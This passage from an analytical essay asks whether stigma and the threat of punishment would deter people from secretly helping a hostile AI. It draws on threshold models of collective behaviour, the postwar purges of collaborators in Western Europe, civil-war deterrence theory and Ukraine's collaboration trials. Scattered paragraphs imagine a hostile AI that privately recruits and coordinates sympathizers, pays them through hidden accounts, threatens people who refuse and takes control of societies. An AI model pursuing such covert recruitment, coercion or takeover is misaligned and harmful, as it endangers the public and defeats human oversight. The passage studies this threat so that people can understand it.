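If *p* is 0.4, the same person waits until they expect open support to exceed 40 percent, though their private support is still 0.8. Among such people, open support could fall to zero without anyone changing their mind.

Kuran's model takes private opinions as given, so it doesn't prove that stigma leaves them unchanged. People who never hear anyone defend a cause may lose interest in it over the years or never consider it. The model also suits ordinary citizens better than people who could change the outcome of a conflict. That power would give them a reason to act that Kuran leaves out, and they could act without saying anything in public.

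### How silence can break

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter studied what happens when people wait for each other in this way. He defined a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before that person will. His main example was a riot, but the model applies to any choice between acting and not acting that depends on what others do.

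Suppose 100 people sympathize with a condemned cause, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must speak up before they will. One person has a threshold of 0, two have a threshold of 2, and the other 97 have thresholds of 3, 4, 5 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 speaks, but everyone else is waiting for at least two speakers, so the other 99 stay silent.

If one of the two people with a threshold of 2 had a threshold of 1 instead, that person would join the first speaker. Two speakers would be enough to bring in the person whose threshold is still 2, three would bring in the person with a threshold of 3, and so on until all 100 had spoken. Open support would grow from one person to 100, although the average threshold would fall only from 49.51 to 49.50.

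Granovetter also gave a general rule. If *r*(*t*) is the share of people who have acted by a given time, and *F*(*r*) is the share whose thresholds are *r* or lower, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

The process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. To predict where it will stop, an observer would need to know almost everyone's threshold, and people who are hiding their views won't reveal theirs.

Real people are less rigid than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, replaced the fixed thresholds with probabilities, so that people sometimes act a little early or hold back a little late. If *L* percent of the group has acted, someone with a threshold of *T* percent acts with probability

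1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

The smaller *m* is, the more erratic people are. With *m* = 0.2, one of Macy and Evtushenko's settings, a person with a threshold of 2 who sees one speaker out of 100 has about a 45 percent chance of speaking anyway, so it would hardly matter that nobody has a threshold of 1. They found that a little randomness made outcomes much less sensitive to such gaps and could start a cascade even when nobody had a threshold of 0. Both effects were stronger in larger groups. A silence that looks stable in a large population might therefore end without any obvious cause.

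### Movements and lone helpers

Even if stigma changed nobody's mind, it could still reduce collaboration. People who never mention their sympathies recruit no one, and each might believe they were the only sympathizer. Kuran points out that members of a movement give each other company, support and a sense of importance, and a cause with few open members can offer little of this. It would also struggle to find leaders, because anyone who led in public would face the full stigma.

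All this would matter a great deal if a hostile AI needed a mass movement, but less if it wanted a few secret helpers, who wouldn't need a crowd or inspire one. Human conspirators have to find each other, and stigma makes that dangerous. But a sympathizer could talk to an AI in private, and the AI could coordinate people who never met. Stigma might make those conversations more important to sympathizers by cutting them off from friends who could have changed their minds.

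If stigma already leads millions of students and employees to hide harmless AI use, then secrecy about AI does little to identify who is dangerous. In the bargaining experiment by Godazgar and colleagues, players gave worse deals even to people who might merely have let an AI act for them. Someone who had helped a hostile AI in a small way, before understanding what it was, might also be too ashamed to report it.

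Stigma would probably reduce the number of ordinary people who openly sided with a hostile AI. The case that it would stop a determined person working alone is much weaker.

### Telling the two apart

Researchers could start by asking the same question directly and indirectly, as Ling, Kale and Imas did. If stigma only hides support, people should admit to less support when asked directly than when asked indirectly. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Social Desirability Atlas* that indirect methods can confuse people or make a topic seem more sensitive. A better test would compare what people say with records of what they do, such as logs of AI use.

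Surveys would also be poor at detecting very rare views. If one person in 100,000 were willing to help a hostile AI, a survey of 10,000 people would have about a 90 percent chance of finding nobody, even if everyone answered honestly. If a survey did find a few, some might be joking or have ticked the wrong box.

Almog's experiment compared workers whose reliance on AI was private with workers whose reliance was visible. Adding a third group, who were observed but could easily hide their reliance, would test whether stigma reduces AI use or hides it. If this group used the AI as much as the private group, stigma would have led them to hide their use. If they used it less, they would probably have come to disapprove of using it themselves, or at least to feel ashamed of it.

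Changes in stigma over time would provide another test. Support that stigma had only hidden should reappear soon after the stigma lifted, while people who had truly changed their minds should return slowly or not at all. But open support could also rise suddenly because people had started hiding their opposition. Kuran notes that many of the Shah's supporters switched to Khomeini's side as the Shah's defeat began to look likely. If a hostile AI seemed to be winning, some of its new supporters might be just as insincere. To find out how many, researchers would need answers given in secret both before and after the change.

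## How Western Europe punished wartime collaborators

Someone who knowingly helped a hostile AI would be more like a person who served an occupying army than like the students and freelancers in the studies of AI use, who risked looking lazy or losing some work. Western Europe dealt with many thousands of such collaborators after the Second World War. Germany invaded Denmark and Norway in April 1940 and the Netherlands, Belgium and France in May. In all five countries, some citizens joined fascist parties, informed on their neighbors, fought in German uniform or grew rich on German contracts. After the liberations of 1944 and 1945, their compatriots purged them through trials, dismissals, public disgrace and, especially in France, killings.

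### The laws behind the trials

After fleeing to London, Norway's government wrote increasingly harsh treason laws (Seemann 2019, *Citizen Outcasts*). A decree of October 1941 let courts take away traitors' civil rights for life. Another, in January 1942, made it a crime to belong to Nasjonal Samling, Vidkun Quisling's fascist party, even for members who had done nothing else. The resistance inside Norway then drafted a broader decree, which the government adopted in December 1944. It applied to the whole occupation, although Norway's constitution forbids retroactive laws. The government's legal committee recognized the conflict but gave way, partly because it feared that crowds would lynch people if the law looked weak.

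According to Statistisk Sentralbyrå's *Statistikk over landssvik 1940-1945* (1954), the official Norwegian statistics on the trials, the new laws also extended the death penalty from military law to the ordinary criminal code. People who had left the party before the January 1942 decree almost always escaped punishment, which made the retroactivity somewhat less harsh. Norwegian criminal law also required a careful assessment of a defendant's intent, but Vaale, in *Intended Pariahs*, finds that the authorities punished most of some 30,000 passive party members after only a summary assessment.

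The Belgian government in London also revised its criminal code and handed collaboration cases to military courts. Belgium had not carried out a peacetime death sentence since 1863, but now it executed people by firing squad. The Dutch government in exile issued its own decree in December 1943. According to the Oranjehotel memorial, a former German prison, the Netherlands brought back the death penalty, punished membership of the Dutch Nazi party retroactively and held suspects in camps without a judge's order. The Dutch system combined criminal, administrative and disciplinary courts, according to Brants in *Complicated Legacies of Justice*.

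France was in a more awkward position because its wartime government at Vichy had collaborated. Charles de Gaulle's rival authority in Algiers set up a purge commission in August 1943, according to the local-history publication CEHM (2025). Its first prominent defendant was Pierre Pucheu, a former Vichy interior minister, whose trial opened on 4 March 1944 and who was executed 16 days later. French courts could mostly rely on existing treason articles, but in August 1944 the provisional government added a new offense, national indignity, for conduct that fell short of treason.

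Denmark passed its treason law only after the Germans had gone, so it applied only to past acts. *From Revenge to Probation Service*, by Lyngholm and Lundtofte, reports that the law restored the death penalty and set a minimum sentence of four years. Under the official comments on the law, courts were to set aside the idea of educating the offender. At a meeting of Danish criminal-law experts a few months later, it was described as "the most reactionary, expertise-defying law passed in living memory".

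### How many people the purges reached

The table lists the main national totals. The French figures come from Bergère's *L'épuration en France*, except for the number of death sentences, which a school exhibition at the Collège Les Hautiers takes from a book by the historian Nicolas Beaupré. Most of the Belgian figures come from Martin Conway's *Justice in Post-War Belgium* (1997). *Belgian and Dutch Purges after World War II Compared* (Huyse, 2009) gives the numbers punished in Belgium and the Netherlands. For the Netherlands, the Dutch historical society KNHG (2025) gives the number investigated, and the Israeli research institute JCFA gives the numbers of death sentences and executions. The Norwegian figures come from Statistisk Sentralbyrå and from *The Last Word*, part of Seemann's later book on the trials. Lyngholm and Lundtofte give the number of Danes convicted. Percentages are shares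 of the whole population at the time, and a dash marks a figure that none of these sources gives.

| Country | Investigated | Punished | Sentenced to death | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 311,263 (0.8%) | about 98,000 (0.2%) | over 7,100 | about 1,500 |
| Belgium | 405,067 (4.9%) | about 80,000 (1.0%) | 2,940 | 242 |
| Netherlands | about 425,000 (4.6%) | about 110,000 (1.2%) | 152 | 40 |
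| Norway | 92,805 (3.2%) | 46,085 (1.6%) | 30 | 25 |
| Denmark | – | about 13,500 (0.3%) | – | – |

Norway punished the largest share of its people, and both *The Last Word* and Vaale describe its purge as the most comprehensive of all. Belgium and the Netherlands, however, investigated a larger share. Investigations often ended without punishment. Belgium prosecuted 57,254 people, about one for every seven files it opened, and Norway dropped 37,150 cases for lack of evidence.

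Countries that punished a larger share of their population did not necessarily execute a larger share. French courts punished a much smaller share of the population than Norwegian courts did, but France executed about 37 people per million inhabitants and Norway about 9. Belgium executed fewer than one in ten of the people it condemned to death, while Norway condemned very few people but executed nearly all of them.

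Some of these totals are disputed. Official French inquiries in 1948 and 1952 counted 791 and 767 executions. Bergère's total of about 1,500 is higher mainly because it includes 769 executions ordered by military tribunals. *L'épuration en France* (Rousso, 1992) had already argued that earlier counts probably understated the legal purge. The Chemins de mémoire interview *Jean-Marc Berlière*, with a historian of the French police, gives 1,500 as the number of death sentences rather than executions. That looks like a mistake, because the exhibition at the Collège Les Hautiers reports more than 7,100 death sentences and nearly 800 executions, and the execution count evidently leaves out the military tribunals.

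The Belgian figure of 80,000 punished is larger than Conway's number of prosecutions, presumably because Huyse includes people who lost rights without a trial. *Special Jurisdiction (Netherlands)*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists 145 death sentences and 42 executions, which differs slightly from the table. The Dutch and Belgian execution counts also include some Germans. These discrepancies don't change the general picture, but small differences between countries in the table don't mean much.

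### Killing, trial and disgrace in France

The French purge began before courts had been set up to conduct it. In the summer of 1944, resistance groups and improvised courts-martial shot suspected collaborators, often because of a rumor and with no lawyer present. A 1981 survey counted 8,142 such killings in 84 French departments. Later research raised the count by about half in several of them, and Berlière thinks the true total may be between 12,000 and 14,000. American war correspondents, shocked by what they had seen, helped to spread a much higher figure of 105,000. Killings outside the law outnumbered legal executions by at least five to one. Their rate varied widely by department, from none to five or more per 10,000 inhabitants on Bergère's map.

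Berlière's example from Paris shows how loosely the killers chose their victims. Communist-led resistance fighters took over a dental institute and killed between 40 and 46 people there, including 11 women. Some were accused of collaboration, but others were former communists or people whose neighbors or business rivals had denounced them. After the restored authorities ordered the group to hand over its prisoners, the fighters moved the killings to the banks of the Seine at night. They weighted the bodies with stones, so they evidently knew they were breaking the law.

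De Gaulle said in Rouen in October 1944 that only the state could deliver justice. He wanted to limit the purge to a "handful of scoundrels", partly to protect the idea that very few French people had betrayed their country. Special courts of justice, with jurors appointed by the resistance, tried 57,954 people for treason and similar crimes. A High Court tried Vichy's ministers, and three of the men it convicted were executed, including Pierre Laval, who had led the government.

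Less serious cases went to civic chambers, which judged another 69,797 people for national indignity, an offence that could consist of no more than speaking up for Vichy. The penalty, national degradation, removed a person's civic rights but left them at liberty, and about 95,000 people received it. The chambers forgave 3,184 of the people they convicted because those people had helped the resistance. National degradation was a kind of official stigma that let the state mark many people as disloyal without needing prison cells for them.

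According to the exhibition at Les Hautiers, French crowds shaved the heads of about 20,000 women, typically ones accused of relationships with German soldiers. Belgian crowds did the same, and in Antwerp women suspected of collaboration were put in the lion cages at the zoo. In the Netherlands, according to the Anne Frank House's *Day of reckoning*, the victims included women whose only known connection was a husband in the Nazi party. None of this required a trial or proof that the woman had helped Germany's war effort. Crowds punished closeness to the enemy, which they could see for themselves, and picked victims who were easy to reach.

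### How badly people wanted punishment

The best evidence comes from Belgium, where censors opened many thousands of letters a week. In April 1945 they reported a unanimous desire to see traitors punished. People may exaggerate in letters, and the censors may have shared the feeling, but Conway finds that the public demanded more than any major party did. He thinks people turned against Hubert Pierlot's government, which resigned in February 1945, more because it failed to meet these demands than because food and fuel were short.

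The anger peaked that May. In Ronse, resistance members had put up posters telling ten families to leave. After Germany surrendered, crowds across much of Belgium wrecked collaborators' houses, marched them to war memorials and drove them out of town. Most of the violence was symbolic, though people in Ostend threw a former Gestapo employee into the harbor, where he drowned. The return of emaciated prisoners from German camps and of suspected collaborators from Belgian ones had made the mood worse. The police commander in Mons reported that people were furious because no collaborator had yet been executed there and because businessmen and farmers rumored to have profited from the occupation had gone unpunished.

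But in September 1944 the crowds had mostly caught suspects and handed them to the authorities, and Conway thinks the rioters of May 1945 saw themselves as making up for the courts' failures, so they were not simply rejecting the law. The feeling also passed fairly quickly, and by the autumn of 1945 the censors had stopped mentioning it.

During the war, Norway had promised severe punishment for collaborators, partly to prevent this kind of violence. The liberation was fairly calm, but ordinary people still imposed their own penalties. Workers went on strike for a "patriotic workplace", and a housing company asked the government for legal grounds to evict tenants convicted of treason. Nobody would speak to the families of party members. *The Last Word* cites an estimate that the reckonings, official and private, affected 12 percent of the population.

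Such widespread anger also led to accusations against people who had not collaborated. According to the Anne Frank House, some Dutch people used the purge to settle personal scores, and resistance members sometimes came under suspicion because they had talked to Germans to get information.

### Who paid and who escaped

People who had worn a German uniform, worked for the German police or informed on others generally fared worst. Norwegian statistics allow a comparison. Among men punished for "active" treason, a category that included many informers and volunteers for the German front, 83 percent received a sentence of prison or forced labor. Among those punished for economic treason, 26 percent did, and most of the rest paid a fine or lost some rights. (The worst informers and volunteers are not even in the first group, because anyone sentenced to more than three years generally fell under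 a harsher law.)

Economic cases were also less likely to lead to any punishment. Norway closed about 16,300 of them by mid-1950 but punished fewer than 4,000 people for economic treason. That is about one person for every four cases, compared with one for every two across all treason cases. Nearly half of the people punished had done nothing except belong to the party.

Some of this gap has an innocent explanation. Investigators could check a membership card quickly, but they had to trace contracts and decide which were improper. Norwegian prosecutors had to wait until the autumn of 1946 for Supreme Court rulings on important profiteering cases. Building a road for the Germans under pressure also arguably did less harm than handing a neighbor to the Gestapo.

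Influence also affected who was punished. In Belgium, leading industrialists such as Baron De Launoit lobbied the prime minister, Achille Van Acker, to end the investigations into their wartime business. They argued that by keeping factories open they had provided jobs and saved the country from starvation. In May 1945 the government redefined economic collaboration to cover mainly people who had worked eagerly for the Germans, and said that investigations must not hold up the recovery of industry and farming. Conway concludes that very few major industrialists or senior civil servants were ever held accountable for what they had done, whereas many of those convicted were poor, minor culprits whom Belgians called *lampistes*.

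France disciplined between 22,000 and 28,000 civil servants, and 166 of its prefects, who ran the departments, lost their posts. Its committees on illegal wartime profits issued about 123,000 summonses. But penalties for officials could be light. In Université Laval's *Les misérables* (2007), Bergère says that administrations often just moved a suspected official to another part of France, delayed a promotion or accepted a resignation. In Amsterdam, some policemen who had collaborated went unpunished and later rose to the top of the force.

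The courts also took a narrow view of what collaborators had done wrong. Norwegian courts concentrated on treason against the state and largely passed over Norwegians' part in deporting the country's Jews. According to Brants, Dutch courts treated the murder of about three-quarters of the Jewish population as background to some of the crimes they tried. Someone who had done terrible harm to a minority could therefore be judged mainly for disloyalty to the nation.

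The timing of a trial greatly affected the punishment. Courts dealt with simple cases first, while anger was high, and by the time they reached the complicated ones the public had begun to lose interest. Lyngholm and Lundtofte show that this had perverse results in Denmark. Volunteers for the German army received the four-year minimum sentence in 1945, but parliament halved the minimum in June 1946. One volunteer, imprisoned in Viborg, wrote to the police chief to point this out and ask for a shorter sentence. Many minor offenders had already served their time before the milder rules could help them. A newspaper joked that Danish lawyers had invented a system that caught minor offenders and let major ones escape.

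Norwegian sentences also got shorter. Statistisk Sentralbyrå compared adults without a criminal record who had committed similar kinds of treason. The share sentenced to at least a year fell from 49 percent in 1945 to 32 percent in 1947 and 18 percent in the early 1950s.

### Early release

The number of imprisoned collaborators fell quickly. France held more than 40,000 people for collaboration in early 1945, 20,000 in 1947, 6,000 in 1950 and fewer than 1,000 in 1954. It passed amnesty laws in 1951 and 1953. Norway had 7,945 treason prisoners in January 1946 and 173 in October 1951. The steepest fall, from 3,431 to 2,025 in three months, came in the summer of 1948, when a new law allowed many prisoners out after half their sentence. Belgium never declared an amnesty, but it released many prisoners early in the early 1950s and left some former collaborators without civil rights for decades.

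According to a review of Peter Romijn's book *Snel, streng en rechtvaardig* ("Swift, Stern and Just"), the Dutch conditionally released more than three-quarters of those detained, and there were only a few hundred breaches of the conditions. Critics such as Loe de Jong, the best-known Dutch historian of the war, considered the purge a failure. Romijn thought this view too narrow given how much work a barely recovered country had taken on, and the reviewer agrees.

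Norway soon softened some of its penalties. The 1944 decree had required a complete loss of "public trust" for anyone sentenced to more than six months, which barred them from voting, from many jobs and from owning some kinds of property. In August 1945, three months after the liberation, the government made this penalty optional. The Supreme Court disliked it even more, and only 48 people received it in full. Historians disagree about how much this matters. Hans Fredrik Dahl argues that practice was milder than the harsh wartime plan, while Baard Herman Borge and Lars-Erik Vaale argue that the trials largely followed the plan. Seemann agrees with Dahl about civil rights but thinks Borge and Vaale may be right about the trials as a whole.

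Of the 46,085 people punished, 44,406 received the weaker version of the penalty and lost some rights. Under older laws, many of them then also lost a pension, a university place or a license to practice a trade. In 1949 parliament restored political rights to those sentenced to a year or less, effective from the fifth anniversary of the liberation.

Denmark's change of course began in September 1945, when Mogens Fog, a resistance hero who was by then a minister, wrote in a resistance magazine that permanent exclusion would create a "criminal pariah caste" hostile to democracy. The law of June 1946 allowed release on probation, and a new state office found clothes and small loans for some of the people it supervised. Only 26 percent of convicted collaborators served their full sentences. Lyngholm and Lundtofte stress that the authorities acted out of fear of what thousands of angry outcasts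 might do, and not at all out of forgiveness. The authorities thought a steady job was the best protection.

Most of those released found work, but neighbors and colleagues were slower to relent than the state. One young man who had served in the German forces took six months to find a job and lost it after eight days, when the other workers told the boss to choose between him and them. A woman who had informed for the Germans moved to Copenhagen and found a job in a shop, but ten years after the offense an anonymous caller told her employer about it. Nearly everyone in Lyngholm and Lundtofte's sample ended up living somewhere new, and some changed their surnames.

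The worst offenders often found it easier to return to normal life than minor offenders did. Of 67 former members of a brutal police force that had worked with the Germans, 50 had good prospects by the end of their probation, while only about a third of the minor offenders settled smoothly into steady work. The policemen were released later, when jobs were easier to find and people had already vented much of their anger on those released first.

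### What held the punishment back

Governments needed people to work. In November 1947 Norway's chief prosecutor called for moderation because new prosecutions would disrupt the economy and the calm that reconstruction required. By the end of 1945 Van Acker, who had taken office promising to strike fast and hard, was saying that nobody rebuilds on hatred. Purging experienced people could also do harm. France disciplined more than a third of one of Vichy's paramilitary police units and about a tenth of the Paris police, and Berlière partly blames the loss of capable officers for the rise of organized crime after the war.

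The second restraint was fear of permanent division. Fog expressed this fear in warning of a pariah caste, and it also worried the Norwegian government, which found that its trials were deepening the hostility they were meant to end. Neither restraint shows that the public had stopped condemning collaboration. They wanted severe punishment immediately, and in the first two years the authorities gave them much of it, mostly by punishing people who were easy to convict and replace.

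If a society defeated a hostile AI, it would probably be as angry with the people who had helped the AI as Western Europeans were with wartime collaborators. But it might also need to repair power grids and computer networks, and some of the few people able to do so could be among the suspects. It might then punish an ordinary sympathizer who had posted messages of support more harshly than an engineer who had secretly given the AI access to a system.

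## Does the prospect of punishment deter collaborators?

The trials of 1945 could have deterred only people who had expected them several years earlier. A French clerk or Norwegian farmer deciding in 1941 whether to work for the Germans had to guess who would win the war, because their own side could punish them only if Germany lost.

### When collaboration pays

Suppose someone cares only about what they personally stand to gain or lose. They will collaborate if

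g + (1 − w)G > w × p × S

The immediate gain is *g*, such as wages, food or escape from danger. *G* is the reward if the occupier wins. *w* is the probability the person gives to their own side winning, and *p* is the probability they give to being punished if it does. *S* is how bad the penalty would be, on the same scale as the gains.

With *g* = 0, *G* = 10, *p* = 0.5 and *S* = 20, the expected reward is 10(1 − *w*) and the expected penalty is 10*w*, so collaboration pays when *w* is below one half. In general, it pays when

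w < (g + G) / (G + pS)

Either doubling the penalty or making punishment certain lowers this threshold from a half to a third. An immediate gain of 5 raises it to three quarters. With an immediate gain of 10, anyone who has the slightest doubt that their own side will win is better off collaborating.

The penalty needed to deter collaboration rises quickly as people lose hope of winning. For someone who gives their own side a 5 percent chance, it would have to exceed 380, 19 times the original. No penalty is large enough to deter someone who is certain the occupier will win for good. People in occupied Europe could hope for armies from abroad, but if an AI had taken control of every human society, nobody would be left outside to liberate the rest or hold trials.

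Distrust of the AI would help deter collaborators. If people thought there was only a one-in-five chance that it would keep its promise, *G* would fall from 10 to 2 and the threshold from a half to a sixth. But *G* also includes avoiding any punishment the AI might inflict, if it won, on people who had refused to help, so a believable threat could raise *G* again.

The formula leaves out conscience. Many people would refuse to collaborate even if they would gain from it, so the threshold is only the point at which punishment would stop deterring people who were otherwise willing.

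### Did people switch as Germany began to lose?

If the formula is roughly right, collaboration should have fallen after the German defeats of the winter of 1942–43. The occupied Soviet Union fits this fairly well. *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (Kalyvas, 2006) cites evidence that Russian peasants were more willing to work with the Germans when the Germans seemed to be beating the partisans, and drifted toward the partisans when they did not. By 1944, between 10 and 20 percent of the partisans were former collaborators. But by one estimate, at least 80 percent of those who joined the partisans after the spring of 1942 did so unwillingly or because they had no alternative. Some of the switching therefore depended on which armed group had reached the village, rather than on who people expected to win the war.

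In December 1943, Vichy's censors in France's Montpellier region read 4,352 letters that mentioned acts the government classed as terrorism. Of these, 3,976 were hostile to the resistance and 142 were sympathetic. Some writers may have guessed that censors would open their letters, and people could dislike sabotage without wanting Germany to win. Still, the figures don't suggest that the population had switched to supporting the resistance as soon as Germany started losing.

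Vichy founded the Milice, a force that hunted resistance members, in January 1943, so its recruits joined when Germany was already in trouble. Kalyvas cites a study of court records by the historian Paul Jankowski, who found that between a quarter and a third of the recruits had joined to avoid forced labor in Germany. Some signed up on the day their summons arrived. Only about 5 percent joined out of conviction. Young men in the countryside avoiding the same draft were more likely to join the resistance. For those who joined the Milice to avoid forced labor, the immediate escape seems to have outweighed a penalty that might come years later, and where young men lived affected which side could offer that escape.

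Patriotism didn't reliably prevent collaboration either. Kocher, Lawrence and Monteiro argue in *Nationalism, Collaboration, and Resistance* that political competition within France and the international situation kept French nationalism from turning into wholesale resistance.

So the prospect of German defeat did change behavior, but more slowly and less completely than the formula implies.

### Threats during the war

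Resistance groups did not have to wait for victory to punish people. When they killed an informer, the penalty no longer depended on who won the war. Kalyvas has a condition for this case. Secretly helping the rival of whoever controls an area is too costly when

pu > (1 − p)i

Here *p* is the chance of getting caught, *u* is how much a person loses if caught, and *i* is how much they gain by helping the rival. If *u* is 20 and *i* is 10, a one-in-three chance of getting caught is enough to deter. The formula has no term for the outcome of the war, so it applies even to people who think their own side will lose.

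Such killings could deter people even when the victims were innocent. The historian Peter Hart compared the Irish Republican Army's victims between 1916 and 1923 with British intelligence records and found that very few had informed, and that the IRA never suspected most of the real informers. Yet British intelligence conceded in a 1921 report that the IRA's campaign against informers was highly effective. Informing is secret, so neighbors usually couldn't tell whether a victim was guilty, and many assumed he was. Kalyvas thinks such killings work as a deterrent as long as the killers avoid obvious mistakes and are believed to have local sources.

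The violence that deterred collaborators also killed people by mistake. One Italian partisan acknowledged the risk of condemning innocent people but asked how anyone could wait for proof, when the proof might be the death or arrest of a comrade. Violence could also backfire, because people who feared the insurgents often joined militias for protection. Betrayal continued despite the threat of punishment. Kalyvas cites an estimate that between 1942 and 1944 the French resistance lost more people to betrayal in its own ranks than to German action.

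The effect of blacklists and radio warnings is harder to judge. The governments in exile made their threats harsher as Germany began to lose the war, so either the threats or Germany's losses could explain a fall in collaboration. Norway's decree of January 1942 against membership of Quisling's party comes closest to a test, because it gave members a reason to leave while a German victory still looked possible. But we can't tell from the trial statistics how many left because of the decree.

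### Control and denunciation

Kalyvas argues that people in a civil war mostly collaborate with whichever side controls the place where they live, whatever they thought before the war. In South Vietnam, the government and its American allies moved many villagers into refugee camps. The camps were full of people who sympathized with the Vietcong, the communist insurgents, and many resented being moved. They kept their sympathies but mostly cooperated with the authorities who ran the camps, which never became a serious security problem.

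Over time, control can also change what people believe. One Spanish town was deeply divided when the Nationalists took it at the start of the civil war. The number of residents who did not perform their Easter duties, a rough sign of opposition to the Nationalists, fell from 302 in 1936 to 58 in 1937. Fear explains much of this initial drop, but the next generation was united and sincerely Nationalist. If an AI held power for decades, people might stop waiting for liberation.

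Control also affects whether people report collaborators. In Kalyvas's model, villagers can denounce a neighbor to the side they favor, which may kill the neighbor. The neighbor's family may then take revenge by denouncing the villager to the other side. If *x* is what the villager gains from the neighbor's death, *y* is the cost of their own death and *q* is the chance of revenge, the villager will denounce the neighbor when

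x > qy

A villager who values a neighbor's death at a tenth of their own life will inform on that neighbor only if the chance of being killed in revenge is below 10 percent. That chance is low where the villager's side is firmly in control. Where the two sides are equally strong, neither can protect its informers, so neither neighbor informs on the other. Kalyvas compares this standoff to nuclear deterrence and thinks fear of reprisals restrains informers far more than other people's contempt does.

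Much of this evidence is anecdotal, though it comes from dozens of wars and from Kalyvas's own interviews in Greece. The theory also describes what most people do, while allowing for a small, strongly committed minority. It predicts that only "martyrs" will work against a side that has total control.

A hostile AI might not control territory as an army does. A person could live in a city with a working human police force while the AI read their messages or paid them through accounts nobody else could see. Both sides could then reach the person, but neither could fully protect them, as in Kalyvas's contested zones. Witnesses might be afraid to report a collaborator even if nearly everyone wanted the AI to lose.

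### August Borms, condemned twice

Belgium had already prosecuted one set of collaborators before 1940. According to 1914-1918-online's *Post-war Repression* (2018), Belgian courts sentenced about 3,000 of more than 5,000 suspects after the First World War. They condemned 41 people to death, but Belgium executed none. Roughly 300 of the collaborators were Activists, mostly Flemish speakers who had worked with the Germans to break up the Belgian state.

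The most famous Activist was August Borms. A court in Brabant sentenced him to death in September 1919, according to the biography on 1914-1918-online, and the authorities later commuted the sentence to life imprisonment. Admirers saw him as a martyr and compared him to Christ, and Flemish nationalist rallies honored him throughout the 1920s.

*Bormsverkiezing en Compromis des Belges* (Wils 1973) recounts that Borms won a parliamentary by-election in Antwerp by a large majority on 9 December 1928, while he was still in prison. Parliament annulled the result, but the vote hastened a clemency law, and he went free early in 1929. According to *August Borms gekozen tot kamerlid*, the Catholics and socialists put up no candidates and urged their supporters to leave their ballots blank, so Borms only had to beat a Liberal. Some of his voters may also have cared mainly about amnesty or the rights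 of Dutch speakers, so his victory does not by itself prove that Antwerp approved of treason.

Borms then collaborated in the second German occupation. *Death Sentence*, a newspaper report of July 1945, says that a court-martial had condemned him again in his absence. A firing squad shot him on 12 April 1946, according to the Levin Chronicle's *Belgian Collaborator Shot* (1946). (*Post-war Repression* dates his two sentences to 1921 and 1944 and his execution to 1944, but the newspaper reports rule out the 1944 dates.)

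Prison evidently did not deter Borms, and it made his followers admire him more. An AI's supporters might also honor their imprisoned members if they already saw themselves as a persecuted movement.

Belgium's leniency after the First World War did not clearly encourage collaboration in 1940. Flemish nationalists knew that the state had executed nobody after that war. But Norway and the Netherlands had been neutral in it, so they had no lenient precedent, and after the Second World War they punished a larger share of their people than Belgium did.

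### How a trusted leader can remove the shame

Many French collaborators could tell themselves that they were obeying a national hero. Marshal Philippe Pétain, who led the Vichy government, had commanded the French army in 1916 at Verdun, one of the most famous battles of the First World War. In *Heroes and Villains*, Cagé, Dagorret and colleagues (2023) used that battle to test whether loyalty to Pétain led to collaboration a generation later.

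In 1914 each French regiment drew its men from particular towns and villages, and the army later rotated its regiments through Verdun. Some happened to serve there under Pétain's direct command, between late February and 1 May 1916, and others arrived later under different generals. Cagé and colleagues compared the regiments' home towns and villages, using a 1944–45 list of collaborators. Places whose regiments had served under Pétain at Verdun had 7 to 9 percent more listed collaborators per inhabitant than similar places in the same department. An earlier version of their paper reports similar effects for people who joined fascist parties, enlisted in German forces or collaborated economically.

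The two groups of places voted alike in 1914, but by 1919 the left's share of the vote was about 11 percent lower in the places linked to Pétain. In 1936 Pétain spoke against the left in a front-page interview two days before the second round of an election, and those places swung toward the right by 7 percentage points between the rounds.

French historians have raised serious objections, which the statistician Andrew Gelman reviewed in a blog post, *Heroes and villains* (2024). By 1916 the army had thoroughly mixed its regiments. Among young infantrymen recruited at Châteauroux who had died by the end of that year, only 10 percent died while serving in the town's own regiment. The list of collaborators is also of uncertain origin and incomplete. It has 9,403 names for a fascist party with at least 40,000 members.

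Cagé and colleagues replied that the mixing would make them underestimate Pétain's influence. Gelman agrees that it would on average, if the mixing was unrelated to later collaboration, but points out that a weaker effect is also easier to confuse with other differences between regions. The list averages only 2.42 names per municipality, so the result could reflect whose names got onto it rather than who collaborated. The voting results avoid this problem and are more convincing, though they show political loyalty to Pétain rather than willingness to serve the Germans.

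Even if the estimate is right, a town that would otherwise have had 100 collaborators would have had 107 to 109. But the comparison measures only the extra influence of a link with Pétain's regiments, not how much his example mattered everywhere else in France.

A respected leader can weaken deterrence by making collaboration look honorable and punishment seem unlikely. In the first worked example, if people who obey their own government think their chance of punishment is 10 percent instead of 50 percent, they gain by collaborating unless they think their side has more than an 83 percent chance of winning. A hostile AI would have no war record, but a president or popular public figure who urged people to accept its terms might make collaborating with it seem honorable and safe, as Pétain did for the Germans.

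### Ukraine since 2022

In March 2022, soon after Russia launched its full-scale invasion, Ukraine made "collaborative activity" a crime under Article 111-1 of its criminal code. The main purpose was to stop people in occupied or threatened areas from working with the Russians. Deputat, Syniuk and Demura (2026), in *Four years of “prevention”*, a report for the Ukrainian human rights group ZMINA, give these figures:

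| Year | Offenses recorded | Minor offenses | Serious offenses | Cases sent to court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3,207 | 709 | 2,498 | 984 |
| 2024 | 2,420 | 365 | 2,055 | 853 |
| 2025 | 1,714 | 64 | 1,650 | 523 |

By the end of 2025, Ukraine's security service had investigated 8,780 cases under the article. About 45 percent concerned managerial posts in the occupation authorities, and another quarter concerned posts in their law enforcement bodies. In January 2026 a separate agency, the State Bureau of Investigation, reported 757 collaboration cases and 1,926 treason cases, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *1,600 people suspected of crimes against national security* (2026). Global Rights Compliance's *Judicial practice on collaboration cases* counts 1,880 court judgments for high treason between 2022 and 2025.

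These numbers are compatible with the broad unity Ukrainians showed against the invasion. The security service's total is fewer than one case per 4,000 people in prewar Ukraine. The rate would be much higher in the occupied areas, where the Russians had posts to fill.

But some of the accused were not willing collaborators. Deputat and colleagues found that courts increasingly inferred intent from a person's failure to try to leave occupied territory. Courts convicted people who had worked in fire and rescue units. United Nations monitors have repeatedly objected that Ukraine prosecutes people for work that an occupier may lawfully require of them. By the end of 2025, courts had acquitted defendants in only 11 cases.

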